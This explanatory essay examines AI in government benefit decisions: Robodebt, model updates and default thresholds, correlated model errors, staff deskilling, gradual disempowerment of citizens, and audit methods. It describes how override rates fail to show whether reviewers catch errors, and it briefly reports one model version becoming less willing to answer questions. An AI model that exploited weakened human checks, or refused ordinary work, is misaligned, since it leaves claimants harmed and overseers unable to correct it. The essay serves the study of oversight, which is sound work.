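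Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over matching dates. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, in November, and the court declared that the averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. By then the minister had announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

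The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who never paid. The first class action brought A$112 million in compensation. After the Commission uncovered new evidence, a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Payments are due before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but SBS News puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

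Robodebt gives some reason to worry about AI, even though it would be reasonable to blame officials and ministers for a scheme that better software would not have made lawful. Stopping a formula that a schoolchild could check took almost three years of public criticism and two court cases. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission warned that more complex AI could have even worse effects because of its speed and scale, which Robodebt already had, and because people would find it harder to work out where a failure arose.

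The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they needed legislation. Disclosing the rules would have exposed Robodebt's averaging quickly, but a language model has no equivalent line of code for an expert to find. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticisms of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since the scandal protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

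### When an update changes the outcome

The Commission called Robodebt's automation "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed the same until a person rewrote them. A system built on a trained model can change more easily. The supplier may retrain it on newer cases, replace the underlying language model or edit instructions that the agency never sees. Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while but eventually retire it.

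Suppose an agency handles 200,000 claims a year and its system refuses 30% of them. After an update, the system refuses 33%, so 6,000 more people a year lose a benefit even though the statute hasn't changed. Legislators would have asked why if a minister had proposed tightening the rules by that much, but the only announcement of the update might be a supplier's note about improved performance.

The refusal rate could also stay at 30% while the rule changes. If the new version approves 8,000 claims that the old one would have refused, and refuses 8,000 that the old one would have approved, the agency still reports 60,000 refusals, but 16,000 people get a different result. If most of the newly refused claimants have irregular medical records, the agency has in effect adopted a harsher policy towards them. To detect this, the agency would have to run the same past claims through both versions.

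Models with similar accuracy can give different predictions for many of the same people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) compared models that predicted reoffending from a widely used set of US criminal records. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from it for more than 17% of the people. These were alternative models rather than successive versions of one product, but an agency makes the same kind of switch when it replaces a scoring system.

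Language models have also changed noticeably between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the later version was less willing to answer sensitive questions. The older model GPT-3.5 got better at the same task over the same period. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour does not prove a loss of ability. They were right, but the model's behaviour affects a claimant even if the model might do better with a different prompt.

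An update can also make what reviewers have learned about a system's errors out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that people could perform worse with a more accurate version of a system if it made mistakes where they had learned to trust the old one. A caseworker who has learned to double-check scores for self-employed claimants may not notice that the errors now affect claimants with two jobs.

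These studies show that updates can change outcomes and how people work with a system. It is plausible that a language model update has changed who received a government benefit, given how many agencies use such models, but researchers do not seem to have published a measurement of such a change.

In Santoro's hypothetical city, officials approve an update that lets the system set its own intermediate goals. Infrastructure spending gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. The system sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, the extra police record more incidents, and the system treats the increase as confirmation. No single step is clearly a mistake, and the priorities drift without any further update.

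### Defaults as imported policy

An agency that never updates its software may still be applying choices its supplier made. Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a claimant qualifies. Let *R* be the harm of refusing someone who qualifies and *G* the harm of granting the benefit to someone who does not. Refusing a claim does less expected harm than granting it when *pR* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means the agency should refuse when:

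***p* < G / (G + R)**

Many standard tools set the threshold at 0.5 unless someone changes it. That is the right threshold only if a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant are equally bad. If the refusal is four times as bad, the threshold should be 0.2. A claimant with a 35% chance of qualifying would be refused at 0.5 and approved at 0.2. How bad it is to leave a disabled person without income is a political question, and an agency that keeps the default has accepted an answer to it, probably without discussing it.

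The formula is too simple to use as law, since a statute may require evidence that a claimant qualifies, regardless of the expected harm. But the point about the threshold still applies to systems that choose which claims to examine more closely.

Many of a language model's defaults are harder to find than a number on a settings page. Its training affects which topics it avoids, how cautiously it words a conclusion and which considerations it mentions first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that governments therefore import the developer's values along with the product. They compare this with dependence on the SWIFT payment network. A country cut off from SWIFT knows that someone is putting pressure on it, but a ministry may never realise that a model's defaults have influenced its work. This can happen even when the model works as its developer intended.

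Some of the evidence for this is experimental. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite one study that found models reflect their creators' ideological commitments, and another in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their stated views towards the model's. Neither study measured the decisions of a government office, so the claim that defaults move authority from elected officials to developers is an inference from such results.

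As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, agencies can change many defaults through prompts, further training or contract terms. A government can also avoid the supplier's update schedule by running an openly available model on its own computers, but it needs staff who can adapt the model and someone with the authority to decide the new settings. Defaults therefore matter most in places such as a small municipality that buys a finished product and has nobody who can evaluate it.

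### One model in many agencies

Agencies that use the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to both a disability benefit and housing support, and the agency responsible for each wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the agencies' errors are independent, about 25 people are refused both. If both agencies rely on the same model and it leads them to refuse the same people, 500 are refused both.

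Each agency makes 500 errors in both situations, so neither would see anything unusual in its own figures. Independent errors would harm more people, about 975, but nearly all of them would still have one benefit to live on. Identical errors would harm 500 people, all of whom would lose both benefits.

Buying models from different suppliers only partly protects an agency from shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or design made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An agency that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore miss many errors.

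The study tested models on benchmark questions and résumé screening, not on linked government decisions. No one knows how many claimants lose several benefits because of a shared error. Sharing a model also has advantages. People with the same injury are more likely to get the same answer in different regions, and a supplier that finds a fault can correct it everywhere at once.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

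When a rule changes through software, several people can plausibly say that they did not change it. The minister approved a budget, the agency bought a product, the supplier released an update, and the caseworker confirmed a score. In 1980, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of "many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it.

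Thompson asked what each official had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than blaming only the person at the top or everyone equally. Robodebt shows how hard these questions can be to answer even with simple software. Ministers relied on the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, and the Ombudsman had relied on assurances from the departments those ministers led.

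Holding people responsible also took a long time. The Royal Commission's sealed chapter recommended referrals to police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal body, department heads and the public service regulator, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. In June 2024, the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose sanctions. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that by then the regulator had found that seven current or former public servants had breached their obligations.

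The anti-corruption commission later investigated the six people referred to it. In March 2026, it published its finding that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not, according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that one of the two had intentionally misled Social Services officials during preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission. Morrison was among the four it cleared. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to realise the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

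In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. The caseworker in the disability claim is in this position, since her name is on a refusal that depended on someone else's threshold.

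Elish's idea has some experimental support. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made a mistake. Participants blamed the driver more than the car. However, the participants were judging short stories about traffic, and a court or parliamentary committee would have more time and evidence. Robodebt fits the theory poorly, because the scheme removed most of the human reviewers and the official findings concerned senior people. The people who received its debt notices bore most of the harm.

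The problem of many hands predates AI, which might reduce it in routine casework by replacing dozens of officials with one system that has a named owner. But AI probably makes Thompson's question about ignorance harder. The Australian government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, from which the Commission could establish who had known about the legal advice in February 2015. If a supplier's update changes the refusal rate, there may have been no briefing or meeting, and everyone in the ministry could truthfully say they did not know. If the ministry had kept a log of which version handled each claim, it could still identify the day the rule changed. The log would be more precise than an official's memory of a meeting, but it would not show who should have checked the update before it went live.

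## The loss of expertise and whether it feeds on itself

A ministry that logs every version of its software still needs someone who can tell whether a new version treats claimants correctly. The best judge of this is usually an official who has assessed many claims herself. If software does most of the assessing, the ministry may gradually run out of such officials.

Researchers call this loss of expertise deskilling or skill erosion. Much of it is harmless. Officials no longer need to add up long columns of figures by hand, for example. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) consider it a problem when workers stay accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to take over if the software fails. A caseworker is in that position when she signs refusals she could not have worked out herself.

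The greater worry is that the loss of expertise could feed on itself. Caseworkers who assess fewer claims get worse at it, so they catch fewer of the system's mistakes. The agency then leaves more to the system, and the caseworkers get even less practice. New recruits start with the system and never learn to assess a claim without it, so once the older staff retire, the agency has nobody left who can.

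| Step | What has to be true for the decline to continue |
|---|---|
| Officials practise less and lose skill | The skill fades without practice, and training does not make up for it |
| Less skilled officials check less well | Checking a claim takes much the same skill as assessing one |
| The agency delegates more | Managers miss the extra errors, or respond by relying on officials even less |
| Newcomers never learn the work | New staff start on AI-assisted cases and have no other way to learn |

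Even if all of this is true, the decline may stop by itself. Suppose an agency hands 10% of its claims to AI, and the resulting loss of skill leads it to hand over another 5%. If each round is half the size of the one before, the total approaches 20% and goes no further. In general, a first step of size *d* leads to a total of:

***d* / (1 − *g*)**

Here *g* is the size of each round relative to the one before, and the formula holds when *g* is below 1. If *g* stays at 1 or more, the agency ends up delegating everything. A study can show that one step happens without showing that *g* is close to 1, and nobody seems to have measured *g* in any organisation.

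### Experienced staff who stop practising

Some of the most direct evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

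This was not a randomised trial, and the patients examined without AI may have been different once the tool was available. A newer Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age, their final rate was about the same as their initial one.

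The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, with a range of uncertainty from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the estimated fall was 7%, with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of between 11% and 24% would fit both studies, although they counted different kinds of growth.

The Norwegian trial also has problems. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Less experienced doctors might also have improved over a year or more, which could have hidden a loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time.

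In both studies the doctors still examined every patient themselves, and the AI only added marks to the screen. A caseworker who confirms an AI's score may not assess the claim at all, and would then lose more practice than the doctors did.

A longer case comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years it used software that automated the accounting for its clients' fixed assets, including the complicated depreciation figures for tax forms, and then dropped the software to simplify its IT. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues were asking about automation in general when three experienced accountants told them that they now struggled to do this work. One, with 15 years at the firm, described "feeling uncertain regarding how one should carry out the task".

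The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people and concluded that relying on the software had made both the accountants and the firm complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, to keeping up their own competence and to checking its output. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues compare this to a pattern from systems theory called "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens the ability to solve the underlying problem and so increases the need for it. One of their examples is a tired person who drinks more coffee instead of sleeping better.

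This is the closest thing to evidence of the whole loop, but it rests on what people at one firm remembered, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Still, the case suggests that an organisation can lose a skill without realising. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same case, described the software as "seemingly effective". The firm discovered its dependence on the software only after giving it up.

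The accountants also slowly relearned the work by doing it, which suggests that lost skills can be recovered. But accountants at many other firms know how to handle depreciation, while a benefits agency may have nobody outside to ask. Its way of judging whether someone with a back injury can do seated work may exist only in the habits of its own staff.

### Newcomers who never learn

There are better experiments on people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library, a package of ready-made code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library. Half could use an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

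The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap Shen and Tamkin report as 17%, and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. This is relevant to oversight because the quiz tested the skills people need to check AI-written code, not the ability to write it.

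How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin used the screen recordings to sort its users into six patterns. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 minutes for those who had it write everything. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

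Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three larger experiments on simpler tasks. The researchers gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem in a series, then let some participants use it in a sidebar while working through them. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

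| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved alone, after AI help | Problems solved alone, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment screened everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in all three experiments, although the difference in the second was not statistically significant. There was no penalty for skipping, so the researchers treat it as a sign of giving up. In casework, someone who gives up on a difficult file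 can simply confirm the score.

In the second version, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because the people who asked for them may have been unusually determined. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, well above the people who never had access to it, even though neither group had help. That difference must come from chance or from the kind of people who turn down help. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons do not establish cause.

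These sessions took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students after 48 hours and found that 41% of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who had worked without it. On one of the tasks, the students without AI spent nearly twice as long, which may be why they remembered more. Even so, a caseworker needs to remember something about a decision from last month if a tribunal asks her to explain it.

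AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from participants who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

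There is fairly good evidence that people who let AI do an unfamiliar task learn less about it, at least in the short term. The evidence that any use of AI has this effect is much weaker. A new caseworker who asks an AI why a surgeon's letter matters might learn faster than one who has to wait for a busy colleague. One who asks it for a finished assessment probably learns very little, but a manager with a backlog has more reason to encourage that use.

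### When weaker checking leads to more delegation

None of these trials tested whether people who have lost a skill are worse at catching an AI's mistakes, though it seems obvious that they would be. Checking can also take less skill than doing the work. The law students in the Los Angeles trial managed it with little experience of debt cases, although they were mostly checking facts.

It is less certain that weaker checking leads to more delegation. If officials miss more mistakes, a sensible agency should notice the rise in wrong decisions and rely on the system less. Expertise will keep declining only if managers miss the extra mistakes too or blame them on officials.

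Both could happen. In the earlier example, a system gets 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong and a reviewer catches 65% of its errors. Suppose she catches only 30% after several years with little practice.

| | Reviewer in practice | Reviewer out of practice | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs she corrects | 650 | 300 | 0 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Override rate | 11% | 7.5% | 0% |
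| Wrong final decisions | 800 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

When the override rate falls from 11% to 7.5%, a manager who looks only at that rate may think the system has improved. A manager who measures errors finds that the reviewer now adds more than she corrects. Letting the system decide alone would reduce wrong decisions from 1,150 to 1,000, so he takes her out of the process. This is the right choice given the reviewer he has, but the agency made only 800 wrong decisions when she was in practice. An agency can therefore have good reasons each time it delegates more and still end up worse off than it began.

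Some evidence suggests that managers could easily miss the loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles with AI performed better than they later did alone, so anyone who judged them by their assisted work would have overestimated their own ability. Song Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even when one has used it to support practice and the other to replace it. Supervised contests that prohibit AI appear to admit the programmers who kept practising and exclude the others.

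Individuals may also find it hard not to delegate. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. These were online workers who wanted to finish a paid task, but officials with many files to clear by a deadline may feel a similar pressure to finish.

Liu and colleagues suggest a psychological version of the loop. Once people are used to AI finishing a task in seconds, doing it themselves feels like more effort than it used to, so they delegate again. This would explain why participants gave up more often, but the researchers did not test it over repeated sessions.

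No study follows an organisation from a loss of skill to a decision to delegate more because of it. The accounting firm delegated less, dropping the software while its staff depended on it. Appeals, court cases and newspaper reports can also interrupt the loop by exposing errors that managers missed. They did so in the Robodebt scheme, although it took years.

### What is known about public agencies

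The participants in these skill studies were programmers, students, doctors, accountants at a private firm and people recruited online, not officials making government decisions. Officials could be more vulnerable to losing their skills, because eligibility rules are obscure and a claimant cannot take her case to a competing agency. But many officials stay in the same job for decades and some work under formal training requirements, which could make them less vulnerable.

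The limited evidence about government concerns the make-up of its workforce. A study of AI exposure in US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024 found a shift towards expert roles. Exposure normally means how much of a job AI could in principle do, so it is a poor guide to how much officials used AI. Most of that period also came before agencies gave chatbots to large numbers of staff.

If AI takes over routine work and agencies hire more people who can handle difficult cases, agencies may gain expertise rather than lose it. But a growing share of experts can also mean that there are fewer junior staff, and today's experts mostly learned by doing junior work. An agency could look more expert for ten years and then have nobody to promote. Data that end in 2024 are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, and job titles do not show whether a senior analyst could still do the analysis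 without AI.

The US federal government has since lost knowledge much faster than AI could plausibly have eroded it. The cuts that began in 2025 were a political decision rather than an effect of AI, and they left the government with nearly 238,000 fewer employees. Many of those who left accepted offers to resign or retire early, and others were laid off.

Departures on this scale make the effect of AI hard to study. An agency may answer appeals badly in 2027 because its caseworkers relied on a model, or because the person who understood the appeals rules left in 2025. An evaluator who compared the agency before and after it adopted AI would attribute the effects of both to the software.

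The cuts could also start the loop from outside. An agency that has lost a fifth of its reviewers may delegate more to AI because it has little choice, and the remaining staff will have less time to check the results or train anyone. AI might still be better than leaving claims unanswered. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that an agency needs enough employees to absorb crises and turnover without losing what it knows. A headcount that looks efficient in an ordinary year may be too low to do that.

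### A state that depends less on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) see the loss of expertise as part of a larger change. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They say these social systems serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because the systems need human labour and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

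A government today needs workers to pay taxes and officials to carry out its policies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if it drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. It could also use AI to influence what citizens think, making it harder for them to organise against it. They might still vote, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring them between elections.

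Oil states offer a rough comparison, since they can also raise revenue without taxing much labour. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that oil exports were associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, using data from a much longer period. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Revenue from AI might therefore be less dangerous where democratic institutions are already strong, although the comparison is limited because an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers.

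Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", which bears more directly on expertise. When people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to teach it and workers have less reason to learn it, even before AI can do it well. Suppose a ministry closes its training programme for caseworkers in 2027 because it expects AI to assess claims by 2030. If the system performs poorly in 2030, the ministry may have to use it anyway because it has not trained new caseworkers. This can happen even if no existing caseworker has lost any skill. The mechanism is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues describe it for firms and workers in general and do not measure it.

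In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey discuss how AI that people already use affects civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They think these institutions can adapt and keep their legitimacy because the people in them have defined roles, work together and challenge one another. They argue that AI, because of how it is built, erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from each other.

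Isolation can also cause a loss of information that the skill studies miss. Suppose a new caseworker does not understand the rule on treatment gaps and asks a chatbot instead of the senior colleague at the next desk. She may get a good answer, but her colleague does not find out that the rule confuses people, and so does not raise it with the policy team. If thirty caseworkers do the same, the agency loses a warning that its rule is badly written, even though they all got the help they wanted.

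Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions, which goes well beyond the evidence. The trials support their claim about expertise only for people who delegate heavily, and institutions have survived other technologies that reduced conversation between colleagues. Hartzog and Silbey infer the likely effects from the features of AI systems and don't measure any institution's decline. Their argument is more convincing as a guide to what an agency should watch for than as a forecast.

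Kai Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gives a more careful version of the concern, also without data. He assumes that AI does every task perfectly and asks what people would still need to know. He answers that somebody must be able to set its goals, explain and contest its results, and refuse or change the arrangement. He calls the loss of these abilities "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from ordinary deskilling, because it can happen while specialists keep their skills and the outputs get better. A benefits agency might have excellent data scientists, fast decisions and a formal appeals office, but nobody who could tell a claimant why the rule on treatment gaps exists.

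*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is more conjectural. It simulates governments in a future where AI is as capable as people. In the simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards. These estimates come from equations that Sahoo chose, without data from any institution. The paper also assumes that recovery becomes infeasible once capacity drops below a certain level, which is the point a sceptic would dispute.

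### Replies to the pessimists

One reply is that officials who no longer assess routine claims may lose that skill but could learn to test systems, investigate unusual cases or explain decisions to claimants. Agencies have limited time for training, and keeping everyone proficient in work that software does reliably would leave less time for these new skills. The federal shift towards expert roles is consistent with this argument.

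This reply works best when the new skill does not depend on the old one. An official can schedule interviews well without ever having kept a paper diary, but she may not be able to judge whether a model assesses disability claims correctly if she has never assessed one. She could compare its decisions with those of experienced caseworkers, but some caseworkers would then have to stay in practice. An agency might need 20 such people rather than 2,000. That would be much easier than preserving everyone's skills, though a group that small would also be easy to cut in a bad budget year.

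Schmitz and Bryson reply that the harm depends on design. They argue that "ethics sinks", their term for arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines, result from badly designed technology or institutions and are not an inevitable effect of AI. They would allow AI in a bureaucracy only if human lines of accountability stay clear, the people who use it can verify that it works, and it does not weaken the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law or provide long-term stability.

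Schmitz and Bryson do concede to the pessimists that AI could reduce the variety of moral outlooks among officials. Officials with different outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle, so a government could find it easier to push an extreme policy through a more uniform civil service. Their requirement that officials can verify the system also assumes that officials have kept enough skill to do so, which is doubtful if the loss of expertise feeds on itself.

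The trials give the design argument some support, because people who asked for explanations generally did better than those who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues doubt that design changes, such as having the AI reply with questions, will help much, since people can always switch to another AI that just gives the answer. An agency has more control over the software on its staff's computers, and could have the system withhold its recommendation from trainees until they have written their own. Trainees would then clear fewer cases, and Shen and Tamkin's pilots suggest that some would open a chatbot on their phones.

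The most optimistic reply is that AI could make complex government easier to understand. Caputo's argument that oversight fails because it takes too much work applies inside agencies too. A new official cannot read 40 years of memos to find out why a benefit has an odd exception, and often the only person who remembers is about to retire. A model that searches the archive could find the memo that explains it in seconds. An agency that has lost a tenth of its staff might recover knowledge this way that would otherwise be gone.

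A model can recover from an agency's archive only what someone wrote down. Experienced caseworkers also know that one clinic always fills in the form badly, or that claimants with a certain condition tend to understate it. The archive may contain none of this. Agencies could interview caseworkers about such things before they leave, and a model could make the interviews easy to search. If the agency still hires caseworkers, this would make it cheaper to train them.

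## Tests that officials can run

The override rate alone tells a manager very little about whether her caseworkers still catch the system's mistakes, though she will probably look at it first because the software already counts how many outputs they change. If two offices each handle 10,000 claims and reviewers in both change 200 outputs, the offices have the same override rate, even if one misses many more mistakes than the other.

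| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the system gets wrong | 200 | 1,500 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers correct | 180 | 150 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers overturn | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 1,400 |

Office A has an accurate system and careful reviewers, while Office B has a poor system and reviewers who approve nearly everything. The override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is again the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they overturn. The manager knows the override rate but not *e*, *c* or *f*.

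Counting how often caseworkers agree with the score has the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement does not distinguish a person who reached the same conclusion independently from one who relied on the AI. Some researchers instead measure the "switch fraction", or how often people drop their first answer in favour of the AI's. An agency could do this too, but its caseworkers would have to record a view before they saw the score. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that pilots and audits of fraud detection tools should examine how people use the output as well as whether the model is accurate.

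The override rate is still worth watching for sudden changes, or for a caseworker who never overrides anything. But to estimate *e*, *c* and *f*, an agency has to check some cases against answers it trusts, or create cases whose answers it already knows.

### Reconstructing the grounds of past decisions

One test is to have staff work out the grounds for a decision without asking the system. Someone outside the team draws a random sample of closed claims. A reviewer gets each file without the score, the AI summary or the decision letter, and writes down what she would decide and why. She then reads the letter, and may find that she disagrees with the decision or agrees with it for a different reason.

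US states do something close to this with unemployment insurance (UI). The Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* describes it as "reconstructing the UI claims process" for samples of payments and denials. The method predates current AI and tests the whole process, whatever mix of people and software made the decision.

The Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* sets out the steps. Each week, software from the department picks denied claims at random, and every state must sample at least 150 a year of each of three types. State investigators then review the records and contact the claimant, employers and anyone else with relevant information. The results for the year to June 2023 were:

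| Reason for denial | Denials | Cases investigated | Improper denials, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.26% ± 0.78 |
| How the job ended | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.05% ± 0.65 |
| Other conditions, such as looking for work | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.94% ± 0.69 |

Together these rates imply about 740,000 improper denials. States had corrected roughly 120,000 of them before the investigation. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that the improper share of denials ranged from 9% to 19% over ten years.

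Investigators also record denials that were correct but were made for the wrong reason or through a faulty procedure. In California, 97% of denials in the first category contained an error. Nearly three quarters of those errors involved the rules for checking a different period of earnings, and the claimants did not qualify anyway. An audit of outcomes alone would have passed these cases, even though the state had not followed its own procedure.

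Good reconstruction is expensive. In a 1991 pilot on paid claims, telephone investigations cost about half as much as in-person ones, but in three of four states they found only 60% as much overpaid money. States now interview fewer than 1% of denied claimants in person, and they don't interview the claimant at all in 43% to 57% of sampled denials, depending on the type of denial. The investigators also work for the state whose decisions they check.

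Suppose the benefits agency in the disability claim reconstructs 300 refusals and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For any sample without failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

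A failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 600 failures among 60,000 refusals a year. The sample also gives little information about small groups. If only 15 of the 300 files came from self-employed claimants, the failure rate for them could be as high as 18%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only 65%, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.5%. At the US rate of improper denials, a sample of 300 would contain more than 30, so an agency that finds none should check whether its reviewers are missing failures.

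At two hours a file, 300 files would take one person about 16 weeks. The test shows whether the agency can justify its decisions from the evidence, but not what caused them. A reviewer might find a good reason to refuse the warehouse worker, but one that had nothing to do with her low score.

### Planting errors

To measure *c* directly, a quality team can put known mistakes into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. For example, it could invent a claimant with strong medical evidence and attach a score of "unlikely to qualify". The team has to withdraw each case before it affects anyone, so it should use fictitious claimants, block payments and letters on their files, and keep a list of every case it plants.

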